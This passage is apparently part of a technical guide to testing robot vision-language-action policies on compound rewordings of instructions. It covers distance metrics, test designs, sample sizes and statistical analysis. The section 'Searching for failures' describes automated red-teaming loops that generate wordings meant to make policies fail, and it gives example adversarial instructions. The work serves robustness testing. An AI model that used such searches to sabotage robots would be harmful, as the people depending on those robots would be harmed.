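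### Measuring how far the wording has moved

Kim and colleagues score each rewording by its *paraphrase distance* (PD), which combines a change in keywords with a change in sentence structure.

For keywords, a program extracts the content words from both sentences and uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar representations, and their cosine similarity is close to 1. The program finds the best match in the rewording for each original word and averages the results:

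$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos\big(e(o_i),\, e(p_j)\big)$$

Here *o*ᵢ is one of the *n* content words in the original, *p*ⱼ is a content word in the rewording, and *e* gives a word's representation.

For structure, the program draws each sentence as a tree that shows which word depends on which. It ignores the words themselves and compares their parts of speech and grammatical roles. The *tree edit distance* (TED) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other:

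$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(T_O, T_P)}{|T_O| + |T_P|}$$

where |*T*| is the number of nodes in a tree. The paraphrase distance is then:

$$PD = 1 - \big(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\big)$$

With the default α of 0.5, PD is the average of the keyword distance (1 − *S*_K) and the structural distance (1 − *S*_T). The table gives the published values for three rewordings of "Turn on the stove".

| Rewording | Keyword distance | Structural distance | PD |
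|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully turn on the stove | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turn on the range | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

For "Turn on the range", the calculation is (0.34 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.36. For "Is the range hot yet?", it is (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65.

The structural distance of "Turn on the range" is suspicious. Only a noun has changed, so the two trees should be identical and the distance should be zero. The two sentences have eight words in total, and 3/8 is 0.375, so the program apparently counted three edits. The most likely explanation is a parsing error. The parser may have treated "on" as part of the verb in one sentence ("turn on" the stove) and as a preposition in the other (turn "on the range", as one might turn on a spot). Without the error, PD would be 0.17, less than half the published value.

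Another odd case is "Put the cheese spread in the vessel", which has a structural distance of 0.43, perhaps because "spread" can also be a verb. Across LIBERO-Para, sentences that only replace a noun with a synonym have an average structural distance of 0.05 to 0.07, so most of them don't have this problem. Testers should still check the parse of any noun swap that scores above zero, particularly in short commands, where a single edit makes a large difference.

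The keyword distance can overstate the difference between synonyms. If "turn" and "stove" are the only content words in the original, a value of 0.34 means that "stove" and "range" have a similarity of just 0.32. Sentence-BERT is given each word by itself, and "range" has many meanings unrelated to cooking. The measure also ignores anything added to the sentence, because it is based only on matches to the original words. Adding "carefully" doesn't change the distance, and neither would adding a long, confusing remark about the weather.

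Kim and colleagues use PD to build a performance score called PRIDE. A success earns the PD of the rewording and a failure earns zero, so difficult rewordings count for more. The published scores reach 69.2 out of 100 even though no type has an average PD above 0.42, so the totals must be scaled, presumably by dividing by the score for succeeding every time. VLA-Adapter has a success rate of 46.3% but a PRIDE score of only 36.1 because its successes are mostly on rewordings close to the original. PRIDE is less useful for testing interactions because it combines distance and success, which the tester needs to keep separate.

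### Why the distance belongs in the records

Two operations usually move a sentence further from the original than one does. In LIBERO-Para, the average distance (PD) is 0.03 for an added adverb, 0.12 for a contextual noun synonym and 0.19 for both. A robot could fail on the combined rewording only because the sentence is less familiar overall, in which case it might fail just as often on a single rewording at the same distance. To check whether the combination itself causes failures, the tester needs the distance of every sentence and some single rewordings that are as far from the original as the combined ones.

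PD is a reasonable guide to difficulty. Across the types of rewording, its correlation with success ranges from −0.67 to −0.88 for the seven policies. But it ranks some types in the wrong order. Coordination has a higher average PD than a common noun synonym (0.21 against 0.11), yet the robots succeed more often with coordination (80.2% against 71.8%). The keyword distances, 0.03 for coordination and 0.17 for the synonym, put them in the right order. Recording PD's two components separately is therefore better than relying on their average.

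The keyword distances also show a problem with the LIBERO-Para compounds. Contextual noun synonyms have an average keyword distance of 0.18 when used alone. Adding "carefully" or "Could you" shouldn't increase this, since the measure ignores added words. But the average is 0.24 when noun synonyms are combined with an adverb and 0.25 when they are combined with an embedded command. With almost every action operation, the combined distance is 0.05 to 0.08 higher than expected from the two separate distances.

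The combined rewordings may replace more nouns than the single rewordings do, or use less familiar synonyms. The mix of original instructions may also differ, because the cells for noun synonyms alone contain 74 and 87 sentences, while most of the combined cells contain about 100. The combined rewordings don't exactly match the single ones, and this mismatch could explain some of the apparent interaction between action and object wording.

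A rough calculation suggests the effect could be large. A noun synonym alone lowers average success by about 24 points. If the loss grows in proportion to keyword distance, an extra 0.06 of distance would lower success by another 8 points, about half of the 17-point shortfall from the additive prediction. The loss may not be proportional, so the true figure could be quite different. Rerunning the comparison with identical nouns in the single and combined sentences would show how large the effect is.

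Sentence length is also worth recording. Coordination, subordination and polite requests all lengthen a sentence, so a policy that fails when they are combined may be reacting partly to the number of words. Moskalenko and colleagues added irrelevant remarks before or after otherwise unchanged commands. On LIBERO-Goal, π0's success rate fell from 91.5% with the original commands to 77.9% with three to five extra words and 44.8% with seven to ten. The words in a compound paraphrase are relevant to the task, so they may do less harm.

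## How to select which combinations to test

Thirteen paraphrase operations can form 78 pairs. LIBERO-Para covers the 30 pairs that join an action change to an object change, which leaves 45 pairs of action operations and 3 pairs of object operations. Of these 48 pairs, 23 are impossible, so 25 remain. Thirteen of the impossible pairs would make the same choice twice, such as two new nouns for one stove. The other ten would apply a new verb, an adverb or a new sentence structure to a question or hint, which contains no command to change.

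Testing 25 more cells of 100 rewordings each looks feasible. It would take about 120 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) at the rate of Kim and colleagues' evaluation, which took about 194 GPU hours in total.

But people don't stop at two changes. Longer combinations are easier to count if the operations become six choices that every instruction has to make:

| Choice | Options for "Turn on the stove" | Number |
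|---|---|---|
| Verb | Turn on, switch on, fire up | 3 |
| Adverb | None, carefully | 2 |
| Sentence structure | Plain, coordination, subordination | 3 |
| Form of request | Command, statement of need, embedded command, permission request, question, hint | 6 |
| Noun | Stove, cooktop, cooker | 3 |
| Noun modifier | None, kitchen | 2 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 648 combinations, or 444 without the impossible questions and hints. (Coordination and subordination can share a long sentence, but treating them as alternatives keeps the scheme simple.)

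With 100 rewordings of each, testing seven policies on all 648 combinations would take nearly 2.3 million trials and about 3,100 GPU hours. Testing only the 444 possible combinations would take about 2,100 GPU hours. The two versions of π0.5 used 140 of the original 194 GPU hours, so testing one fast policy would take far less time. Other systems could take longer. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used more than 580 GPU hours for 78,604 runs with older policies in a different simulator, over five times as long per run as the estimates above.

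Most testers will therefore have to pick a subset, and the right subset depends on what they want to know.

### Full factorial designs

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of a few chosen operations. Two operations need four instructions, three need eight and five need 32. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose operations that fit together in every combination.
2. Fix the exact words for each operation and write all the instructions.
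3. Run every instruction on the same tasks and starting arrangements.
4. For each pair of operations, average the success rates over all settings of the other operations, then calculate the interaction.

For a verb synonym and an adverb, the calculation in the last step is:

$$I = \bar{p}_{11} - \bar{p}_{10} - \bar{p}_{01} + \bar{p}_{00}$$

The first subscript shows whether the verb is new, the second shows whether the adverb is present, and the bar means an average. This is the additive rule applied to averages. A tester who prefers the log-odds rule can fit a logistic regression to the same trials.

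The design is efficient because every trial contributes to every estimate. With five operations, each of the four averages covers eight instructions. The design can also measure interactions among three or more changes, such as an adverb that does harm only when both the verb and the noun are new.

However, averaging can hide how the interaction between two changes depends on a third. If a new verb and an adverb together lower the success rate by an extra 20 points when the noun is also new, but by nothing extra when the noun is familiar, the averaged interaction is −10 points. This describes neither case, so testers should look at the separate rates before quoting the average.

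The main drawback is that each added operation doubles the number of instructions. The results also apply only to the words tested. A policy may handle "cooktop" well and "hob" badly, so a tester needs to try several wordings of each operation before drawing general conclusions about, for example, noun synonyms.

### Half the instructions

A *fractional factorial design* tests only some of the combinations and relies on interactions among three or more operations being too small to matter. For five operations, 16 of the 32 instructions are enough to separate all ten pairwise interactions.

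Suppose the operations are a verb synonym (V), an adverb (A), a subordinate clause (S), an embedded command (E) and a noun synonym (N). One suitable half consists of the instructions with an even number of changes:

| Changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Turn on the stove |
| V, A | Carefully switch on the stove |
| V, S | Switch on the stove so that it becomes hot |
| V, E | Could you switch on the stove? |
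| V, N | Switch on the cooktop |
| A, S | Carefully turn on the stove so that it becomes hot |
| A, E | Could you carefully turn on the stove? |
| A, N | Carefully turn on the cooktop |
| S, E | Could you turn on the stove so that it becomes hot? |
| S, N | Turn on the cooktop so that it becomes hot |
| E, N | Could you turn on the cooktop? |
| V, A, S, E | Could you carefully switch on the stove so that it becomes hot? |
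| V, A, S, N | Carefully switch on the cooktop so that it becomes hot |
| V, A, E, N | Could you carefully switch on the cooktop? |
| V, S, E, N | Could you switch on the cooktop so that it becomes hot? |
| A, S, E, N | Could you carefully turn on the cooktop so that it becomes hot? |

Six of the ten pairs are within-axis compounds of the kind that LIBERO-Para lacks.

The tester has 16 unknowns to estimate (one baseline, five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions), so 16 instructions are just enough. To find the interaction between the verb and the adverb, the tester sorts the instructions into four groups of four: both changes, only the verb, only the adverb, and neither. The tester then applies the formula above to the group averages. In every group, each of the other three changes appears in half of the instructions and each pair of them appears together once, so their effects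 cancel.

The effect of all three together doesn't cancel, because the combination of S, E and N appears once in the verb-only group and once in the adverb-only group, but never in the other two. If that trio lowered performance by an extra 20 points and nothing else interacted, the calculation would give a *positive* interaction of 10 points between the verb and the adverb. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. Repeating the tests in this half of the design, however many times, can't distinguish an interaction between two operations from one among the other three.

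The assumption is safer when the operations do less damage. If a policy starts at 100% success and the proportional rule holds, the three-way interaction is 0.8 percentage points when each of three operations removes 20% of the remaining successes, but 12.5 points when each removes half. A half fraction therefore suits adverbs and polite questions better than hints with new nouns.

The design also contains no single-operation tests, although it estimates their effects, so a tester can't compare "Carefully switch on the stove" directly with its parts. A tester could instead use the same number of instructions to run the original, the five single changes and the ten pairs. This alternative needs no assumption about larger combinations, but it estimates each interaction from four instructions instead of sixteen. If the results are equally noisy for every instruction, it needs four times as many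 trials per instruction for the same precision.

A tester can run the half fraction first and, if something looks wrong, run the other half to complete the full factorial. This second half contains the five single changes, the ten triples and the instruction with all five changes.

### Covering arrays

If the aim is only to find combinations that fail, rather than measure interactions, a standard tool from software engineering is the *covering array*. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every option of each choice appears at least once with every option of each other choice.

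The case for testing small combinations rests on studies of ordinary software bugs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions together triggered each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In recalls of medical devices, 109 flaws were described in enough detail to classify. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of them, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

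Later papers extended the finding to thousands of failure reports, according to *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works. If failures need only a few conditions, a test suite that covers all small combinations of conditions will catch nearly all failures, even if it omits most large combinations.

Covering every pair takes fewer tests than covering every combination because each test includes many pairs. A system with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. Covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that did it in 180. For the stove instruction, the minimum is 18 because each of the six forms of request has to appear with each of the three nouns. Covering all triples would take at least 54 tests if every combination were possible. NIST has a tool, ACTS, that builds test suites covering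 combinations of two to six options.

Random selection is simpler but less thorough. Wang and colleagues used it in VLATest to choose objects and positions, and they used a hand-made list to exclude impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a Coke can. If a tester drew 18 of the 648 wordings at random, with repeats allowed, any given pairing of form and noun would have a 36% chance of being missed. The tester would need 81 draws to bring that chance below 1%.

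### A pairwise suite for "Turn on the stove"

A tester can build the 18-instruction suite by hand:

1. Give each form of request three instructions, one per noun.
2. In the questions and hints, leave the verb, adverb and sentence structure alone.
3. In the remaining 12 instructions, rotate the verbs and structures until every verb has appeared with every structure, noun and form, and every structure with every noun and form.
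4. Add "carefully" and "kitchen" to some of the instructions so that each word is sometimes present and sometimes absent with every compatible option.
5. Check the pairs with a short program. The exclusions leave 129 permitted pairs of options.

| Form | Instruction | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Turn on the stove | 0 |
| Command | Go to the cooktop and carefully fire it up | 4 |
| Command | Switch on the kitchen cooker so that it becomes hot | 4 |
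| Need | I need you to go to the cooker and carefully turn it on | 4 |
| Need | I need you to fire up the kitchen stove so that it becomes hot | 4 |
| Need | I need you to carefully switch on the kitchen cooktop | 5 |
| Embedded | Could you turn on the kitchen cooktop so that it becomes hot? | 4 |
| Embedded | Could you carefully fire up the cooker? | 4 |
| Embedded | Could you go to the stove and carefully switch it on? | 4 |
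| Permission | May I ask you to turn on the kitchen cooktop? | 3 |
| Permission | May I ask you to go to the kitchen cooker and fire it up? | 5 |
| Permission | May I ask you to carefully switch on the stove so that it becomes hot? | 4 |
| Question | Is the stove heating up? | 1 |
| Question | Is the kitchen cooktop heating up? | 3 |
| Question | Is the cooker heating up? | 2 |
| Hint | The kitchen stove is still off | 2 |
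| Hint | The cooktop is still off | 2 |
| Hint | The cooker is still off | 2 |

The frames "I need you to …" and "May I ask you to …?" differ from the examples in LIBERO-Para because they have to fit around any command. The single-operation tests should use the same frames.

The suite covers the pair "carefully" and "switch on" three times, but always with at least two other changes, so it doesn't include "Carefully switch on the stove". If the robot fails on "I need you to carefully switch on the kitchen cooktop", any one of the five changes or any combination of them could be responsible.

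The suite also can't estimate interactions, because it gives only 18 success rates. Even if only pairs interact, there are 69 unknowns: a baseline, 13 separate effects and 55 pair interactions (30 cross-axis and 25 others). The obvious design that can estimate them all uses 69 instructions: the original, all 13 single changes and all 55 pairs.

A more serious problem is that covering arrays work best when most tests pass. When a policy passes one of the 12 command-based instructions, the tester can rule out 15 pairs of options as causes of failure. But 12 of the 18 instructions combine a new noun with a reworded action, which the average LIBERO-Para policy fails more than half the time. For a policy that fails whenever it sees an unfamiliar noun, only six instructions would give any information about the other choices. The tester can avoid this by first testing each change alone. If one option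 causes failure, the tester can report it, remove it and build a smaller array from the rest.

It is also unclear whether the software findings apply to robot policies. A bug in ordinary software usually appears every time its conditions are met, while a new verb may only lower a robot's success rate from 95% to 80%. Kuhn and colleagues called for studies of other kinds of system and warned that the method may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events. A robot's movements are such a sequence, though the instruction stays fixed during most tests. Until someone measures how many wording changes it takes to make robots fail, passing a pairwise test suite is weaker evidence of reliability for a VLA than for a web server.

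### Sampling what people say

None of these designs estimates how often a robot will succeed in use, because they choose combinations for coverage or balance instead of frequency. For that, the tester needs a sample of real requests. The expected success rate is:

$$P = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

where *w*_c is the share of requests with combination *c* and *p*_c is the robot's success rate on them.

How often people use each kind of rewording can matter as much as how often the robot succeeds on it. In LIBERO-Para, policies succeeded on average 82% of the time when only the action was reworded, 71% when only a noun was replaced, and 41% with both changes. If these made up 50%, 20% and 30% of requests, the average policy would succeed 67.5% of the time. If they made up 20%, 20% and 60%, it would succeed 55% of the time. Both mixes are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the requests people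 make in real kitchens.

Robot training data is a poor guide to how often people use each combination of rewordings. Even the large DROID dataset has at most three instructions per recorded movement. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used datasets in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* and found little variety in their wording. A tester who sampled in proportion to these datasets would mostly test the sentences that developers find convenient.

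People's own instructions are a better source. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (2026), Srikanth, Liang and colleagues gave 40 people pictures of a scene before and after a task and asked how they would naturally instruct the robot. With five tasks, that could yield 200 instructions. The researchers also asked for an instruction that might confuse the robot, and a sample of ordinary usage has to exclude those responses.

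The tester can then run the natural instructions as written and average the results. Labelling the operations in each instruction shows which combinations are common enough to deserve a factorial test, though the average doesn't require it. Rare combinations will remain poorly measured. If one request in 200 combines a question with a noun synonym, a sample of 400 will contain about two such requests, far too few to detect an interaction.

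### Searching for failures

*Red teaming* means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated it for robot instructions with a loop:

1. A vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and a brief task label, such as "open drawer", and writes several sets of challenging instructions.
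2. The program keeps the most varied set.
3. The robot attempts every instruction in that set.
4. The program adds the failures to the model's prompt as examples, and the loop repeats.

On the CALVIN benchmark, the success rate of a policy called 3D-Diffuser fell from 90% with the benchmark's own instructions to 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench it fell from 79% to 3%, even though the researchers didn't repeat the loop there. They attribute the larger drop to RLBench's training sentences, which come from templates, while people wrote CALVIN's. Many of the wordings that made 3D-Diffuser fail also made a second policy, GR-1, fail.

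Later searches have made robots fail more often. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write instructions, rewarding it when the robot failed. Models trained this way tend to repeat a few tricks, so they designed their method to keep the instructions varied. Average success for π0 and OpenVLA fell from 93.33% to 5.85%.

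That 5.85% is easy to misread. It is the success rate on instructions that a program produced in order to cause failure, so it doesn't mean that the policies fail on 94% of reworded requests. Srikanth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the selection matters, because they ran the same policies on LIBERO-Goal instructions from three sources. Their own method is called Q-DIG. The figures are success rates in percent, before any retraining:

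| Source of instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
| Plain rephrasing by a language model | 90.3 | 90.7 | 28.2 |
| Karnik and colleagues' search | 66.2 | 62.3 | 18.1 |
| Q-DIG | 63.9 | 67.5 | 33.7 |

On the same ten tasks, π0.5 looks fairly robust to plain rephrasings and fragile to ones found by search. Each source provides only two new instructions per task, with 50 trials each, so small differences in the table mean little.

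Q-DIG is the most relevant search for compound paraphrases because it builds instructions by stacking edits. Its archive has room for one instruction in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words and adverbs. In each round, it takes a stored instruction, uses a vision-language model to rewrite it in another style, runs the result and keeps it if it beats the instruction already stored for that style. In the paper's example, "Pick Coke can" becomes "Grab that soda can, buddy!" and then "Carefully grab that soda can, buddy!"

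The score for an instruction is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its success rate. The score peaks at a 50% success rate, so the search favours wordings that succeed about half the time over ones that almost always fail. This may explain why GR00T N1.6 does slightly better on Q-DIG's instructions than on rephrasings not selected for difficulty.

People ranked Q-DIG's instructions as more human-like than those from the other two sources, though their separate ratings didn't clearly distinguish it from plain rephrasing. The search can still produce unnatural wording. One of the failures it found came from an instruction to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". Failing on this instruction is a weakness, but probably not one that will affect the robot's owner.

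Some of the failures carry over to physical robots. Srikanth and colleagues tested four wordings of "push the coke can" from simulation on a real arm, running each ten times. The wordings succeeded 4, 7, 4 and 10 times out of ten in simulation, and 0, 8, 5 and 10 times on the arm.

When a tester searches many wordings for failures, some harmless ones will look terrible by chance. If 1,000 candidates each have a true success rate of 70% and the tester runs each three times, about 27 will fail every time. The tester should therefore rerun the selected instructions and report only the results of the new trials.

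A search that optimises only for failure can also keep finding the same failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which changes scenes instead of wording, reports that such a search clustered around a few arrangements. With instructions, Karnik and colleagues' method reached about a third of the eight styles on LIBERO, compared with 97% for Q-DIG. The comparison favours Q-DIG, which was given those styles as targets, but clustering is still a risk.

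Neither language search runs each edit alone, so a tester cannot tell from either whether a combination is worse than its parts. Limiting the search to the 444 stove wordings with fixed vocabulary would fix this, because every failure would then consist of known edits that the tester could run separately afterwards.

A method from scene testing would suit this restricted search. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a small model on the results so far to predict which untested scenes will fail. One version of their algorithm scores each candidate as:

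$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{predicted chance of failure} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{distance from past tests}$$

The weight α starts near zero and rises to at most 0.85, so the search explores widely before it concentrates on likely failures. Choosing scenes this way lowered GR00T N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. For wording, the distance between two instructions could be the number of choices on which they differ.

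### Choosing by purpose and budget

The costs below assume seven policies and LIBERO-Para's scale of about 100 rewordings per combination, spread over ten tasks.

| What the tester wants to know | Method | Combinations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two or three particular changes interact | Full factorial | 4 or 8 | 19 or 38 |
| Which of five mild changes interact | Half fraction | 16 | 76 |
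| Whether any pair of options causes obvious failures | Covering array plus single changes | 30 | 140 |
| Which of all possible pairs interact | Original, single changes and pairs | 69 | 330 |
| How often requests will succeed in use | Sample of people's instructions | Set by the precision needed | Varies |
| Which wordings fail worst | Adversarial search | Set by the budget | Varies |

A tester who can run only a few combinations should use a full factorial on two or three changes that users are likely to combine. For about 30 combinations, the single changes and the covering array give a broader view, and a small factorial can follow up any suspicious pair. The 69-instruction design is the best choice for a benchmark because it would fill the gap in LIBERO-Para and allow every pair to be compared with each of its two changes alone. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs the usage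 sample, whatever other tests they run, and should keep its results separate from those of an adversarial search.

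## How to run the trials and how many are needed

After choosing a combination of rewordings, the tester runs the combination and each individual rewording under conditions that differ only in wording. Fifty trials per condition are usually enough to detect that a new noun lowers success by 23 points. Detecting an interaction half that size takes hundreds, and the trials have to cover enough different tasks and sentences.

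### The protocol

1. Run the policy on the original instructions and check that it matches its published success rate.
2. Fix the tasks, starting arrangements, random seeds, step limit and goal conditions.
3. Write the sentences, and build each combination from the exact words of the single rewordings that will run alone.
4. From every starting arrangement, run the original instruction, each rewording alone and the combination, one after another on the same machine.
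5. From the same arrangements, run the original instruction twice more to measure the effect of chance, and run the instruction for a different task as a control.
6. Record the robot's path and the positions of the objects as well as success.
7. Calculate the interaction with a rule chosen before the first trial.

The first step is to run the original instructions and compare the success rate with the published one, because a faulty setup can go unnoticed and invalidate the results on rewordings. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) initially got a 30% success rate from OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where its published rate is 84.7%. There was no error message, and the robot's movements looked plausible. The cause was a software library, modified for OpenVLA-OFT, that changed how the older model processed its input. With the standard library, OpenVLA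 scored 85.6%.

The step limit matters because a robot that would have completed the task fails if it runs out of steps. Sawada and Kasahara allowed 300 steps on LIBERO-Goal, half the limit that Liu and colleagues used. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compared two limits, one three times as long as the other, in *HandsOn*, a benchmark for robots with multi-fingered hands. The choice of limit changed which policy ranked higher in 12 of the 28 pairs among their eight main policies.

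The records should include the position of the robot's hand at every step and whether the robot completed any task other than the one requested. Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar check in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, where they give robots impossible requests and sort trials by whether the robot reached the original goal, another known goal, several goals or none. Checking for other completed tasks is easy on LIBERO-Goal because all ten tasks share a scene, and the tester only has to exclude goals that were already met at the start.

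Comparing paths over whole trials can mislead, because a successful trial stops early while a failed one usually runs until the step limit and has more time to accumulate unusual movements. Li and colleagues tried to predict failures from how much a policy's planned movements varied between paraphrases. Their prediction scored 0.84 over whole trials, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 over the first five decisions of each trial. Testers should therefore compare paths over the same opening period.

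### Why interactions need more trials

An interaction is calculated from four success rates, and each adds its own random error. Under the additive rule, with *n* independent trials per condition, the standard error is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_{00}(1-p_{00}) + p_{10}(1-p_{10}) + p_{01}(1-p_{01}) + p_{11}(1-p_{11})}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of trials with the original wording, 72% with a new noun, 66% with a hint and 30% with both, which is close to the hardest cell in LIBERO-Para. The additive interaction is 30 − 72 − 66 + 95 = −13 percentage points.

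| Trials per condition | Margin for the drop from 95% to 72% | Margin for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±23 points |
| 100 | ±10 | ±16 |
| 500 | ±4 | ±7 |
| 1,500 | ±3 | ±4 |

With 50 trials per condition, the 23-point drop is clear, but the interaction could be anywhere from −36 to +10 points.

To plan an experiment, the tester chooses the smallest interaction worth detecting. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level takes:

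$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.6835}{0.12^2} \approx 370$$

trials per condition, where 0.6835 is the sum of the four terms in the first formula. A simple drop of the same size, from 95% to 83%, takes only about 100. Halving the size of the interaction quadruples the number of trials, so detecting a 6-point interaction takes about 1,500 per condition.

Four conditions with 370 trials each come to 1,480 trials. In simulation, these would take about two GPU hours at the average speed of the LIBERO-Para evaluation. On a physical arm, they would take about 49 hours, assuming two minutes per trial including resetting the scene.

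### What pairing gains

Running all four instructions from the same starting arrangement removes some of the noise, because an awkward arrangement can make several of them fail together. To benefit from this, the tester calculates the interaction separately for each setting, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$d_i = y_{11,i} - y_{10,i} - y_{01,i} + y_{00,i}$$

The average of these values is the same interaction as before, but their spread gives the correct margin for paired data.

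The gain from pairing depends on which failures coincide. In the example, if outcomes under the three reworded instructions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another and none with the original, the number of settings needed falls from 370 to about 300. If only the two single rewordings fail together and the combination fails in other settings, the number rises to about 440. Pairing is still worthwhile because it is the only way to count compound-only failures.

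Yin and Zhang ran a small paired test for Goal-100. They ran each LIBERO-Goal task from ten starting arrangements, and repeated each arrangement with the original instruction, a paraphrase and an instruction for the wrong task. Adding a second paraphrase and an instruction that combines both would make it a test for interactions.

Pairing trials doesn't remove chance. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't sample its actions, yet when Li and colleagues ran the same configuration twice on 500 starting arrangements, the outcome differed in 4% of them. They attribute this to small rounding differences when the graphics processor is busy. As a result, even a simple paired drop had to be about 2.6 points for them to detect it with 500 arrangements.

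### Repeated sentences and tasks

The calculations above assume that every trial is independent, which is rarely true in these tests. If a policy doesn't recognise "hob", five runs of "Turn on the hob" will probably all fail, and the last four add little information. With *m* trials in a group and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by a factor of:

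$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With five runs and a correlation of 0.8, this is 4.2, so the five runs are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Testing new sentences is therefore usually a better use of trials than repeating old ones. *RoboSeed* (2026), for example, reports one trial for each of 1,537 language variants in LIBERO-Plus, with a success rate of 83.9%. Repeating some of the sentences, though not all, is still necessary to measure how much results vary by chance.

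A hundred sentences aren't independent either if they describe only ten tasks, because all the rewordings of one instruction involve the same movement and the same competing tasks. Suppose a tester runs 500 settings, 50 for each of ten tasks, and interaction values from the same task have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 5.9 times as large as it would be if the values were independent, and the margin grows from ±7 to about ±18 points.

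Of the policies that Luo and colleagues trained on all their tasks, the best succeeded in 29.1% of 5,000 trials on 50 tasks. The 95% interval was 28.0% to 30.1% when they accounted only for variation between trials, but 22.8% to 36.0% when they also accounted for the choice of tasks.

Resampling the tasks as well as the trials can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA three paraphrases at every step and carried out the movement the policy was most confident in. This raised success by 10 points compared with using one paraphrase. The interval was 3.2 to 16.8 points based on trials alone, but −1.6 to 22.0, which includes zero, when they also resampled the tasks.

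Running more trials per task can't make up for having too few tasks. If the true interaction varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is at least about ±11 points with ten tasks and at least about ±5 with 40. A tester who has only the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks can still report a narrow interval if the conclusion is explicitly about those ten tasks and not about robot tasks in general.

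### Two ways to analyse the results

The simpler method is a *bootstrap* over tasks, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Calculate the interaction for each task.
2. Draw as many tasks as there are in the test, at random and with repeats allowed, and average their interactions.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

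Sawada and Kasahara did this with 40 tasks and 4,000 repetitions. With only ten tasks, the interval tends to be too narrow. A conventional *t*-interval calculated from the ten task interactions is about a fifth wider and is safer.

The alternative is a logistic regression with *random effects*, which are adjustments for groups of related trials:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + \beta_{AB} AB + u_{\text{task}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

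*A* is 1 when the instruction contains the first rewording and 0 otherwise, *B* is defined the same way for the second rewording, and β_AB is the interaction. The last two terms allow some tasks and sentences to be harder than others. The model should also let the effects of *A*, *B* and their interaction vary between tasks. Otherwise it treats an interaction that is large in two tasks and absent in eight as the same in all ten, and the interval will be too narrow.

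This method handles missing trials and unequal numbers of sentences well, and it can separate variation between sentences from variation between tasks. But ten tasks are barely enough to estimate how much the effects vary, so the full model may be hard to fit.

Because β_AB measures the interaction in log-odds, a tester who cares about the number of failures should use the fitted model to predict the four success rates and calculate the additive interaction from those.

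### Testing many combinations

If a tester checks 55 pairs of operations at the 5% level and none of them interact, on average two or three pairs will appear to interact by chance. The *Holm correction* prevents most of these false alarms. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

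Li and colleagues needed this correction when they retrained OpenVLA on paraphrases and tested it on five types of rewording. Typos and unusual capitalisation, the only type whose 95% interval excluded zero, seemed to lower success by 6.8 points. After the Holm correction, the *p*-value was 0.249, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The correction makes interactions harder to detect. In the running example, detecting a 12-point interaction among 55 pairs at the strictest threshold would take about 820 trials per condition instead of 370. The tester can avoid many of these extra trials by naming in advance the two or three pairs that matter most and treating the rest as exploratory. As with adversarial searches, any exploratory pair that looks bad needs a new set of trials.

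### Policies that ignore the instruction

A robot that ignores language will seem robust to every rewording. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LIBERO-PRO* by replacing "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. They concluded that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions.

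That conclusion is too broad. The demonstration uses one task from LIBERO-Object, where the scene often gives the task away. Li and colleagues ran a more systematic test by giving the robot the training instruction for another task while leaving the original scene and goal in place. They calculated the share of success that depends on the instruction:

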